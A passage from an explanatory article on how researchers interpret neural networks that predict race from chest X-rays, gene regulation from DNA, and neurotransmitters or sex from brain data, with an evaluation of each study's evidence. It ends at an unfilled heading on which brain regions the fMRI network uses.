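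*Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity even without an image, from vital signs alone. Groups of patients may differ in health, in treatment or in how well the instruments work on them, and any of these differences could show up in hospital data.

#### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change one feature at a time, as the engineer did in the clinic example. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) did this in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, with an image generator trained to reproduce both the X-rays and the network's scores for them. A program adjusted the generator's internal settings one by one and picked out those that changed the score most. A panel that included a radiologist and social scientists then compared pairs of images, one with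 more of each feature and one with less.

The method can expose an obvious shortcut. Thicker eyeliner made one network more likely to predict anaemia from a photograph of the eye. It also made the network more likely to predict that the patient was a woman, and anaemia is common in women of reproductive age.

For race, the panel described three features. The score for "Black" rose with more visible bones and fell with larger upper lungs and with collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs. More visible bones may mean denser bones, and some studies report that average bone density differs between racial groups. The panel warned that this difference may come from the environment rather than biology. It also considered the other two features likely confounders. Enlarged upper lungs, for instance, are a sign of chronic lung disease, and some studies have found that doctors screen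 Black patients for it less often.

The collarbone result was the opposite of what the panel expected. Collarbones sit higher in bedside images, and Black patients are in hospital more often, so the panel expected high collarbones to raise the score for "Black". In the training data, however, White patients made up a larger share of the bedside images than of the standard ones. This may explain the result, and it shows that race and view were related in that collection. If that relationship can reverse from one collection to the next, a network that depended on it would do badly at other hospitals, so the collarbones are unlikely to be the main source of the signal.

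Lang and colleagues did not measure how much of the network's accuracy the three features explain, and they stress that their method does not establish causes. Their bone result is compatible with the earlier capping test, since a network can respond to bones even if it can predict race without them.

#### Measuring the share explained

*DREAM*, a 2025 preprint by Gadgil, DeGrave and colleagues, does put a number on it. The abstract, listed among Stanford University's *All Publications*, reports a network that predicted race from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.96. The researchers then used a technique called removal via balancing. It gives some test images more weight than others until a suspected feature is equally common in every racial group and no longer helps to predict race. The share of the performance that the feature explains is

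(AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

The denominator is the largest possible drop in AUC, from the original value to the level of guessing. The features the team had identified explained about 15% of the network's ability to predict race. Balancing them would lower the AUC from 0.96 to about 0.89, so a network would still predict race very well without them. Features identified with the same approach explained about 42% of a network's ability to predict sex from close-up images of skin lesions.

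The 15% may include the effects of features that nobody has named, because balancing one feature also partly balances anything that tends to go with it. The remaining 85% is unexplained. It may consist of many small differences in exposure, posture, illness and treatment, so it is not necessarily biological.

*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and concludes that race prediction in medical imaging is "largely driven by non-biological confounders". The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays and selected those that it classed as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Their system then described in words how the two sets differed, for example in how often there was air around the lung. Such differences can suggest confounders, but they do not show whether the network relied on them or how much, so this evidence does not justify the word "largely".

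### Do diagnostic networks use race?

Hospitals can ask patients their race, so they don't need a network to predict it from an X-ray. The practical worry is that networks trained to find disease may also detect race and diagnose some groups less accurately. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

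Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, then retrained only its last layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, did the same with networks for several diseases of the chest, eye and skin. They found information about age, race and sex in all three kinds of image, and argue that this information leads to unequal accuracy between groups.

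But a network can contain information that it does not use. In the clinic example, an engineer could work out a patient's age from the three neurons even if the final score did not depend on it. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that retraining the last layer therefore cannot settle the question. Sutariya and Petersen describe a comparison from that work in which a network trained on everyday photographs, and never on diagnosis, contained about as much information about race as the disease networks did.

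Glocker's team found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, though it could not exclude a weak effect. When the team resampled the test patients to correct for statistical differences between the groups, an earlier gap in recognising healthy X-rays disappeared, but a gap in detecting fluid around the lungs of Black patients remained.

How much racial information a network picks up also depends on how people prepare the images. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and altered them at random during training. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) had used such alterations to disguise demographic information. Race prediction from Sutariya and Petersen's disease network reached an AUC of only 0.64, against 0.86 in the preprint, but the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. On X-rays from another hospital, cropping the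 image to a box around the lungs lowered the race AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

A network can also treat groups unequally even when its AUC is the same for each. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, published in August 2026, examined 117 networks for chest X-rays at the Boston and Stanford hospitals. None had a statistically significant difference in AUC between races at either hospital. But the false positive rate, the share of healthy patients classed as sick, differed significantly between races in 107 of the networks at Boston and 54 at Stanford. This can happen because giving everyone in one group a slightly higher score doesn't change the AUC within that group, but it puts more of the group's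 healthy people over the threshold for a diagnosis. The higher scores may come from race itself or from something correlated with it, such as the X-ray view.

### The four questions

Experts are generally believed to be unable to read race from X-rays, though this belief isn't based on measured scores. Delavari's team used a network's features to teach ophthalmologists, but nobody has done the same for radiologists.

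The networks' predictions of race depend on features spread over most of the image. Researchers have identified several of these, including how visible the bones are, how large the upper lungs are and how staff took the X-ray. In the DREAM study, the features the team could identify explained about 15% of the performance.

Researchers do not know how the networks combine these features. The experiments with the nine squares show that much of the information is repeated across the image, but not what a network does with the repetitions.

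Researchers also have not established why the features correlate with race. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a study of hidden biases, describes the exact mechanisms as unclear. The signal is real in that it reliably predicts self-reported race at several American hospitals, but it is still unknown whether it comes from patients' bodies, their illnesses, their treatment or the way the X-rays are taken. Researchers could narrow this down by X-raying volunteers of similar health on one machine, with the same settings and posture. If networks still reached an AUC near 0.97, differences in how staff take X-rays could not be the main explanation. Even then, a difference in the body might result from living conditions rather than ancestry.

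## What do DNA models predict that geneticists cannot account for?

Geneticists can test a network's predictions, and often the explanations of those predictions, by changing one letter of DNA in a living cell and measuring what happens. A radiologist who wonders whether a network is reading the ribs cannot change the patient's ribs and take the X-ray again. These experiments have taken geneticists further than the researchers who study retinas or X-rays, but they have also exposed errors that did not show up in the usual performance scores.

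DNA is a chain of four chemical units, or bases, written as A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion of them. A gene is a stretch that cells copy into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein, and a gene's expression is how much RNA a cell makes from it. Other stretches, called regulatory DNA, control how strongly each type of cell expresses a gene. They include promoters, where the copying starts, and enhancers, which can lie hundreds of thousands of bases away. Proteins called transcription factors bind to both, and each binds most readily to a short pattern of bases called its motif. A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from the reference genome, the standard sequence used for comparison.

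Geneticists can usually say how a variant in protein-coding DNA changes the protein, because every three bases stand for one of the protein's building blocks and the whole code fits in a table of 64 entries. Nobody has such a table for regulatory DNA, and over 98% of the variation observed in humans lies outside protein-coding DNA.

### Two ways to train a network on DNA

One way is to train the network on laboratory measurements. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's network of this kind. AlphaGenome takes a stretch of one million DNA bases and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements along it for human cells and tissues. These include how much RNA the cells make from each part, how open the DNA is to proteins, and where particular transcription factors bind. The training data came from the human and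 mouse reference genomes. Two earlier networks, Enformer and Borzoi, work in much the same way but take shorter stretches of roughly 200,000 to 500,000 bases and give coarser predictions. Researchers call these networks sequence-to-function models.

Evo 2, in contrast, learned from DNA alone. It was trained to predict the next base from the ones before it, much as the network behind a chatbot is trained to predict the next word. The training data contained 9 trillion bases from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Researchers call this kind of network a genomic language model.

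Both kinds of model score a variant by comparing the normal sequence with the altered one. For AlphaGenome, a program runs the network on each sequence and compares the predicted measurements. Under the recommended settings, described in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, the program scores gene expression by comparing the predicted RNA over the gene's exons, the parts of the RNA copy that cells keep. For openness, it compares a window of 501 bases around the variant. In an example from Avsec and colleagues, a variant changes an A to a C and affects the gene *APOL4*. AlphaGenome scores the variant −1.52, where zero means no change in expression, and people with the C do express the gene less.

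Evo 2's score for a variant compares probabilities, because the model does not predict measurements. Suppose that, given the preceding bases, it assigns a probability of 90% to A at some position and 2% to G. Changing the A to a G then scores ln(0.02/0.90), or about −3.8, plus any change in the log-probabilities of the bases that follow. A strongly negative score means the altered sequence is unlike the DNA of living things. Harmful changes tend to die out over evolution, so such a variant is more likely to be harmful, but the score does not indicate what the harm would be.

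### How accurate are the predictions?

Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest available competing model in 25 of 26 tests on variants. Several tests used eQTLs (expression quantitative trait loci), variants associated with higher or lower expression of a gene across many people. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so an association alone cannot show which one affects expression. The team therefore used eQTLs that a statistical method called fine-mapping had identified as probable causes.

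| Test | Measure | AlphaGenome | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the variant raise or lower expression? | AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| By how much, and in which direction? | Rank correlation | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| Which variants cause the change in expression? (with extra training) | AUC | 0.75 | 0.71 (Borzoi) |
| Which variants cause disease by disrupting splicing away from the usual sites? | Precision–recall area | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
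| Which rare variants disrupt splicing in a laboratory test? | Precision–recall area | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

In splicing, cells cut some parts out of an RNA copy of a gene and join the rest. The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a model finds harmful variants without flagging many harmless ones. A perfect model scores 1.0, and random guessing scores about the share of variants in the test that are harmful.

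The rank correlation of 0.49 overstates how well AlphaGenome predicts the size of effects. For a set of 17,675 eQTLs, the correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.50 for direction and size together, but only 0.10 for size alone. AlphaGenome often predicts correctly whether a variant raises or lowers expression, but it barely distinguishes large effects from small ones. Its predictions of direction are more reliable when its scores are extreme. With score cutoffs set so that 90% of predicted directions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi covers 19%. Avsec and colleagues also acknowledge that AlphaGenome still has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100,000 bases from the gene and with differences between tissues.

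Evo 2's developers say it predicts the effects of genetic variants without further training on the task. They report over 90% accuracy on variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the tested variants were harmless.

### How researchers find out what the networks use

The simplest method is to change one input at a time, as the engineer did in the clinic example. A program replaces each base in a stretch of DNA with each of the three alternatives and records how the prediction changes. Geneticists call this in-silico mutagenesis, or mutation by computer. A stretch of 1,000 bases needs 3,000 altered copies, and the program must run the network on each one. The bases that most affect the prediction often sit together in short runs, which researchers compare with databases of known motifs.

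For larger surveys, researchers use faster attribution methods. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral sequence, then traces the difference back to individual bases in one pass. The program TF-MoDISco cuts out the short stretches with high scores, lines up those that resemble each other and averages each group into a motif. Because it starts from the network's scores rather than a list of known motifs, it can also find new ones. *Precise modulation of BRG1 levels reveals features of mSWI/SNF dosage sensitivity*, for example, used it on networks trained on data from mouse stem cells to find which motifs were common in different groups of enhancers.

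Those networks were ChromBPNet models, a type that Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues developed to study how open DNA is (*ChromBPNet*, 2025). Each takes 2,114 bases and predicts the openness of the middle 1,000. A common laboratory test measures openness with an enzyme, Tn5, that cuts exposed DNA, but Tn5 cuts some sequences more readily than others. A network trained on the raw data would learn this cutting bias along with the cell's biology, just as an X-ray network can learn the habits of hospital staff. Users therefore first train a separate network on the bias, then train the main network to predict only what the first does not account for.

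This correction can go wrong if the first network also learns some of the biology, because the main network will then miss it. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* reports a check for this problem. Before training 1,015 networks, five for each of 203 cell types, the researchers used DeepLIFT to confirm that the first network had learned the enzyme's motifs but no transcription factor motifs.

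Geneticists already know much of what these methods find in the networks. In-silico mutagenesis showed that AlphaGenome responds to known splicing motifs and to the standard signal that marks the end of an RNA copy. Variants that changed the predicted openness of the DNA had usually altered the motif of a transcription factor known to affect openness, such as NF-κB. These matches are good evidence that the network has learned real biology, since its training data did not include a list of motifs.

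In a few cases, the network's predictions came first and laboratory tests followed. BPNet, a forerunner of ChromBPNet that Avsec and colleagues published in 2021, learned to predict where several transcription factors bind in mouse stem cells. The team found that one factor, Nanog, binds preferentially to motifs spaced about ten and a half bases apart, one full turn of the DNA helix. The network's predictions also implied that one factor can help another bind without being helped in return. The team tested this by editing single bases in living cells, and the results matched the prediction.

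AlphaGenome's predictions for the gene *TAL1* depend on both a known motif and an unexplained one. Some patients with a type of leukaemia have a mutation 7,500 bases from *TAL1* that replaces a C with ACG and switches the gene on. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 bases of that spot had any predicted effect on *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, the prediction depended strongly on a new motif for the transcription factor MYB, which laboratory researchers had identified as the cause in 2014. It also depended on a second motif nearby, similar to those of the ETS family of transcription factors. The second motif is also present in the normal sequence, but changing it there had no predicted effect. Avsec and colleagues write that its role is unknown.

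### Why a list of contributions is not enough

The ETS-like motif matters only in the mutated sequence, so no single number can describe its contribution. An invented example shows the problem more exactly. Suppose a network predicts an activity of 0 for an enhancer without motifs. Adding motif A raises the prediction to 0.2, adding motif B instead raises it to 0.3, and adding both raises it to 1.1. If the motifs worked separately, the two together would give 0.5, so the other 0.6 comes from the combination:

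activity = 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.6ab

Here a is 1 if motif A is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is defined the same way for motif B. The credit each motif gets depends on how the researcher measures that credit.

| Method | Motif A | Motif B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each motif to the empty enhancer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Remove each motif from the complete enhancer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Average the two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

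In-silico mutagenesis corresponds to the second row, because it damages one motif at a time in a complete sequence. Its effects add up to more than the enhancer's activity because it counts the 0.6 twice. The averages add up correctly, but they would be the same for a different enhancer in which A always adds 0.5 and B always adds 0.6. If a variant destroys motif A, activity falls to 0.3 in the first enhancer and to 0.6 in the second. A geneticist who had only the averages could not tell which to expect.

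Motifs can also be redundant. If either of two motifs is enough to switch an enhancer on, removing only one changes nothing, so in-silico mutagenesis gives both a score of zero. The X-ray researchers had the same difficulty when they blacked out squares of their images.

Researchers can test pairs of changes, but there are too many to test them all. In September 2026, Google DeepMind released the AlphaGenome Atlas, a free database for academic researchers with predictions for all 9 billion possible single-base changes in the human genome (Google DeepMind, 2026). Each variant gets a number, and a higher number means that the variant is more likely to cause disease (University of Exeter, *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*). The Atlas saves researchers a lot of computing, but it lists only single changes. A stretch of one million bases, the most AlphaGenome can process at once, allows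 about 4.5 trillion pairs of changes. At one second per pair, one processor would need more than 140,000 years to test them.

Real genomes contain many variants at once, so the effect of one may depend on the others. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for DNA design, includes a task in which AlphaGenome has to pick mutations that change expression in one version of a sequence but leave it almost unchanged in another that differs by a natural variant.

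### Do the models get differences between people right?

Until 2023, researchers mostly tested whether sequence-to-function models could predict which genes cells express strongly and which they express weakly. Doctors would often need a model to predict how the expression of the same gene differs between people. This is harder because two people's DNA around a gene is almost identical, so the model has to get the effects of a few variants right.

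Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression*, compared Enformer's predictions from DNA with gene expression measured in brain tissue from 839 people. Across genes, the predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with average expression. Across people, the correlation for each gene averaged 0.01 over 6,825 genes. It was stronger than chance would explain for 598 genes, but for 195 of those it was negative, meaning that Enformer tended to predict higher expression for people who had lower expression.

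Enformer's predictions for the gene *DDX11* had a correlation of 0.85 with people's actual expression, and they depended on the same variant that fine-mapping had identified as the cause. For *GSTM3*, the correlation was −0.49. A researcher who had looked only at *DDX11* would have had a convincing explanation of the predictions but would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability.

Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, found the same problem in Enformer and three other models, using blood cell lines from 421 people. The models often predicted opposite directions for the same effect, but were more consistent in how strongly their predictions were related to a gene's expression. They seem to detect that a variant affects a gene's expression without learning whether it raises or lowers it.

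The data did contain the missing information. PrediXcan, a much simpler method, fits a separate weighted sum of common variants for each gene, using measurements from real people. Sasse and colleagues compared it with Enformer on 1,570 genes. PrediXcan made significant predictions for 921 of them, all in the right direction, while Enformer did so for 162. However, PrediXcan can't predict the effect of a variant that was not in its training data, and sequence-to-function models are supposed to be able to.

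Sasse and colleagues also traced the errors to particular variants. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined, five or fewer variants determined Enformer's predicted differences. Most of these variants were not in anything resembling a motif. In-silico mutagenesis can therefore correctly show which bases Enformer responds to and still be wrong about the cell.

#### What has changed since 2023

AlphaGenome gets the direction right more often than Enformer. Its developers had not tested it on personal genomes, which they call a known weakness of such models. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) reports such a test for 300 genes in many tissues, with data from 953 people. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with actual expression in 72% of gene-tissue combinations, compared with 45% for Enformer. For one gene, the correlation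 was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome. These percentages include correlations too weak to be useful, and AlphaGenome still did worse overall than simple models trained on data from individual people.

Two teams tried training Enformer further on individual people's genomes. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) trained it on pairs of people to predict the difference in their expression of a gene from the differences in their DNA. For genes in the training data, the average correlation in new people rose from 0.06 to 0.28, about as good as the simple models. It was only 0.17 when the team trained the network on people of European ancestry and tested it on Yoruba people from Nigeria. The extra training did not help for genes that were not in the training data.

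Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) got a similar result with their network, Variformer, in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*. For variants with a clear effect, Enformer agreed with a simple statistical model about the direction of that effect 60% of the time, and Variformer 97% of the time. But the improvement did not carry over to new genes, even when the team increased the training genes from about 300 to about 11,000.

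Extra training thus corrects the predicted direction of particular variants' effects without giving the network a general rule. Rastogi and colleagues found that the extra training worked almost as well when only Enformer's last few layers could change. It had mostly adjusted how the network turns patterns into a prediction, not which patterns it finds, which likely explains why the network learned no general rule. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* also attributes the gains mainly to finding predictive variants rather than learning regulatory rules. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* reports that two newer models, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome, could not predict differences between people for new genes either, even after training on individuals.

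*GenVarFormer* (2025) reports more success with cancer. Its network, trained on tumour mutations, predicted differences in gene expression between samples with an average correlation of 0.22, and reportedly also works for genes it was not trained on. Borzoi's correlation was 0.004, and using the average for each gene and cancer subtype gave 0.07. But Borzoi was not trained on mutations, and tumour mutations differ from inherited variants, so this does not show that the problem is solved for ordinary differences between people.

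### DNA that a network designed

Researchers can also use the models in reverse, to search for a sequence with a desired effect. A program can start from a random sequence, try every possible change to a single base, keep the one that most improves the prediction, and repeat this until the network predicts strong activity in one type of cell and little in others. A laboratory then makes the DNA and puts it into an animal, which can show whether the sequence works even if nobody understands how the network made its prediction.

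In *Nature* in 2024, de Almeida and colleagues reported using neural networks to design 40 enhancers for five tissues of the fruit fly embryo. In living embryos, 31 were active, including 27 in the intended tissue. In the same journal, Taskiran and colleagues started from random sequences and designed enhancers that worked in chosen cells of the fly's brain. Following the search step by step, they saw it create motifs for activating factors and remove motifs for repressing ones, so the design process partly explained the results.

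These results are strong evidence that the networks have learned something about how enhancers work, because the networks could not have memorised designed sequences that do not exist in nature. But a designer needs only one arrangement that works and can choose motifs with strong, clear effects. Predicting what a small variant does in a natural enhancer is harder, so a model can be good at design and still mispredict the effects of genetic differences between people.

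DNA language models can design whole genes. Related genes often sit next to each other in microbial DNA, so researchers gave Evo, an earlier model in the same family as Evo 2, the DNA around genes with a known function and had it generate new genes to go with them. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports that some of the new genes work. Biologists can test what such a gene does before anyone knows why the model produced its sequence.

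### Goodfire's explanations of 4.2 million variants

Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, has tried to explain variants on a much larger scale. Its *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, published in April 2026, describes work with the Mayo Clinic on the variants in ClinVar, a public database of variants and their effects on health. About two million of these are "of uncertain significance", which means nobody knows whether they cause disease.

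The system first applies a small classifier, or probe, to Evo 2's internal numbers for the normal and altered sequences to predict whether the variant causes disease. Other probes, trained to recognise known features such as splice sites and parts of proteins, then measure how much the variant disrupts each feature. The *EVEE* (2026) dataset contains about 4,900 outputs from these probes per variant. Finally, a general-purpose language model uses the disruptions, the disease score and information about the gene to write an explanation.

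Goodfire reports an AUC of 0.997 for the disease predictions on 839,000 variants, while the abstract of the preprint, *EVEE*, gives the same AUC for 833,000. Even if correct, the figure is less impressive than it seems, because the test could only use variants that experts had already classified, and these tend to be easier. Experts also consider computer predictions when they classify variants, so the labels are not fully independent of the kind of evidence the probe uses. Predictions would help most with the two million uncertain variants, but these have no agreed answers to test against. Goodfire also reports good results on laboratory measurements for four genes, including BRCA1. These results are better evidence because the measurements do not depend on experts' classifications.

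The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Goodfire had a language model grade them for 154 well-understood variants, and they averaged 3.8 out of 5. Explanations written without Evo 2, from basic information about the variant alone, averaged 2.8. The grades covered biological accuracy, specificity and how well the explanations described the mechanism, but not whether they reflected how the disease score was produced. There is reason to doubt that they did, because one probe produces the score and separate probes produce the list of disruptions. An explanation may therefore mention a damaged splice site that had no influence on the score. The same doubt arose about whether networks that diagnose chest X-rays use race.

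The system also cannot discover new mechanisms, because its probes detect only features that biologists have already named. Goodfire acknowledges this and suggests adding sparse autoencoders, which find features inside a network without such labels. It describes the explanations as hypotheses that need experiments and expert review. Goodfire and its collaborators reported all of these results themselves, in a preprint still under peer review. For a convincing independent check, other researchers would record the system's explanations for uncertain variants, then edit those variants into cells to see whether the predicted disruptions occur.

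### The four questions

Geneticists cannot tell from the sequence what most regulatory variants do. They can measure the effects in the laboratory, but not for all 9 billion possible changes. For genes that researchers have already measured in hundreds of people, simple statistical models still predict the differences between people better than AlphaGenome does.

Researchers can find out which bases any one prediction depends on. They can do this more precisely than they can find the parts of a photograph that matter to a vision model, because changing a base is a clearly defined step. Many of the important bases belong to known motifs. But most of the variants behind Enformer's predicted differences between people were outside known motifs, and nobody has explained why the network responds to them.

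Researchers mostly don't know how the networks combine motifs. They have recovered some rules about spacing and which factors help each other, but not enough to replace a network with a readable set of rules. The tests on personal genomes suggest that the networks may not have learned general rules for many variants.

Geneticists can explain much better why the features are associated with the outcome than researchers can for retinas or X-rays. A transcription factor binds to its motif and changes the expression of a gene, and experiments can confirm each step. Geneticists still have no such explanation for the ETS-like motif near *TAL1*. Even a correct account of gene expression does not explain a disease, which also depends on what the gene does, how the body develops and the person's environment.

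## What do networks find in brain data that neuroscientists cannot see?

In 2024, researchers reported on a network that identifies the chemical a fly's nerve cell releases, another that distinguishes men's brain scans from women's, and language models that pick out the true results of neuroscience experiments. These systems find patterns in data about the brain, unlike the networks that neuroscientists build to predict how neurons fire. Biologists can test a prediction about a single nerve cell in the laboratory, much as geneticists can test one about a single letter of DNA, but they have no comparable test for a pattern of activity across the whole human brain.

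### The chemical signals of the fly brain

Nerve cells, or neurons, pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. The sending neuron releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Biologists have used electron microscopes to map the synapses of a whole fruit fly brain, producing a wiring diagram called a connectome. The images show which neurons connect but not which transmitter they use, so the diagram does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

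In larger animals, specialists can tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses by the symmetry of the synapse or the shape of the vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold the transmitter. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) write that people cannot do this consistently for invertebrates. They trained a network to choose among six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine and octopamine.

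The true labels came from laboratories that had genetically tagged particular types of neuron, tested them for the molecules associated with each transmitter, and recorded their shapes with light microscopes. This can take weeks per cell type, and biologists know the transmitter of only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the central brain. Neurons of one type look much the same in every fly, so the team could find the tested types in the electron-microscope images. It gathered 356 types from 21 studies and gave every synapse of a neuron the same label, assuming that a neuron releases only one of the six transmitters.

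The network's input was a cube of image data 640 nanometres wide, centred on the sending side of a synapse. The team used images of two flies' brains, one complete and one partial, and held back whole neurons for the test.

| | Whole brain (FAFB) | Partial brain (HemiBrain) |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses with a known transmitter | 211,564 | 840,535 |
| Accuracy per synapse | 87% | 78% |
| Accuracy per neuron | 94% | 91% |
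| Known cell types predicted correctly | 91% of 624 | 91% of 524 |

The network was right for 87% of synapses, while guessing would be right for about 17%. For each neuron with more than 30 synapses in the test, the team took the most common answer among those synapses. If the network's mistakes were spread randomly across synapses, the most common of 30 answers would be wrong for only about one neuron in a million. The most common answer was wrong for 6% of neurons, so the mistakes must cluster in particular neurons.

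Eckstein and colleagues identified some of these clusters. In both brains, the network wrongly predicted dopamine for the Kenyon cells, a large group of neurons that release acetylcholine. It also recognised only about a third of the cell types known to release serotonin, probably because few of them were in the training data.

Neurons that develop together mostly release the same transmitter, so the network might have learned a shortcut, inferring the transmitter from signs of a neuron's origin or its place in the brain. To check, the team trained networks on some brain regions and tested them on others, and did the same with developmental groups. Accuracy stayed high. The network was also accurate in the optic lobes, which process vision and had supplied little of the training data. It correctly identified 96% of some 29,000 acetylcholine neurons there and 87% of some 3,600 GABA neurons.

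#### What biologists do with the predictions

The team has published neurotransmitter predictions for all 136,927 neurons in FlyWire, the newer reconstruction of the whole brain, with a confidence score for each. Biologists use these predictions to propose what a circuit does. For example, one group of 12 neurons carries signals from the fly's ocelli, small light sensors on top of its head. The network predicted glutamate for three of the group's six cell types and acetylcholine for the other three. Biologists therefore hypothesized that the neurons work in pairs, one exciting and one inhibiting, to turn the fly upright when it rolls.

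Biologists can also overrule the network without knowing how it works. One circuit that controls the legs includes six matching neurons, one for each leg, and the network predicted that three of them release glutamate. All six came from a developmental group that mostly releases acetylcholine, so the researchers concluded that all six probably release acetylcholine.

The network gave the same answer in both brains for 95% of the 2,626 cell types that the team matched between them. This agreement is weaker evidence, because the network was also consistently wrong about the Kenyon cells. Laboratory tests are a better check. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes newer tests that detect the enzymes that make each transmitter. These tests have already covered dozens of cell types in the fly's visual system. Even knowing the correct transmitter does not always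 show whether a connection excites or inhibits, because glutamate can do either in the fly, depending on the receiving neuron.

#### What the altered images revealed

Ordinary saliency maps did not help, because the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much. The team instead compared pairs of images that differed as little as possible:

1. A generative network turned a real image of, say, a GABA synapse into an artificial image of an acetylcholine synapse, while keeping irrelevant details such as the angle of view.
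2. The team kept the pair only if the original network classified both images as intended.
3. A program searched for the smallest region that, when copied from the real image into the artificial one, changed the network's answer back to GABA.
4. People compared the pairs and described the differences they saw.

The third step matters because subtracting one image from the other also picks up irrelevant changes. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), which introduced the method, found that subtraction alone worked well on simple images but less well on synapses.

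In the pairs, the synaptic cleft, the gap between the two neurons, looked brighter in acetylcholine synapses than in GABA or glutamate synapses. Vesicles looked larger with glutamate than with GABA. The T-bar, a structure on the sending side, looked darker with glutamate than with acetylcholine. Some differences in vesicle size were smaller than a pixel, so people would hardly notice them in unpaired images. Annotators then outlined these structures in 222 real images without knowing the predicted transmitter, and their measurements confirmed all these differences.

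This is stronger evidence than the retina researchers had for their five features, because Eckstein's team checked that the altered regions changed the network's answer. But the three cues explain only part of the network's success. A simple formula using all three was 52% accurate in telling acetylcholine, glutamate and GABA apart, where guessing gives 33%. The test included only about 44 synapses, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 37% and 67%. Even the top of that range is well below the network's 87% on the harder task with six transmitters. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the features.

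### Telling men's brain scans from women's

Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, and records them over time in each part of the brain. Srikanth Ryali, Vinod Menon and colleagues at Stanford University trained a network to predict people's sex from scans taken while they rested. Most of the data came from about 1,000 people aged 20 to 35 in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study, according to *Breakthrough AI model distinguishes male and female brains with over 90% accuracy* (Dolan, 2024).

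The Stanford group had already used this type of network in a study of autism, *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization* (Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues, 2022), where the input was the activity curves of 246 brain regions. The network slides short filters along the curves, and each filter responds to a particular combination of activity across regions over a few moments. Older methods first calculate functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together, and use only those numbers.

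Neuroscientists do not normally try to read a person's sex from such curves by eye, so there is no human score to compare with. In an earlier study of brain waves recorded from the scalp, *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018) wrote that the task "seems impossible" for people. Their network was right more than 80% of the time, and they traced much of the difference between the sexes to fast rhythms of 20 to 25 cycles per second.

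#### How accurate is the network?

*AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that a deep learning model distinguished male from female brains with 90.2% to 91.2% accuracy in different scanning sessions of the Human Connectome Project. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Deep learning models reveal sex differences in human functional brain organization* (Bownds, 2024), the result generalises across three independent groups totalling about 1,500 people.

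Researchers dispute how well the network generalises. In *Not so binary or generalizable* (2025), a letter to the journal that published the study, Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues point out that it misclassified 18% of people outside its training sample. They add that this error rate matches the average for such studies over the previous 12 years. Researchers writing later papers may overlook this drop in accuracy. For instance, *Deep learning inductive biases for fMRI time series classification* (2025) reports about 90% accuracy and strong generalisation across independent studies for a network of this kind.

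Simple methods based on functional connectivity already reach an AUC of around 0.90 on the Human Connectome Project data, according to the same paper. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the retina, that corresponds to labelling about 82% of people correctly. The Stanford network therefore seems to find something extra in the data it was trained on, but it does no better on new groups than simple methods do on familiar data. The simple methods might also do worse on new groups, so this does not show that the two are equally good.

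#### Which brain regions does it use?

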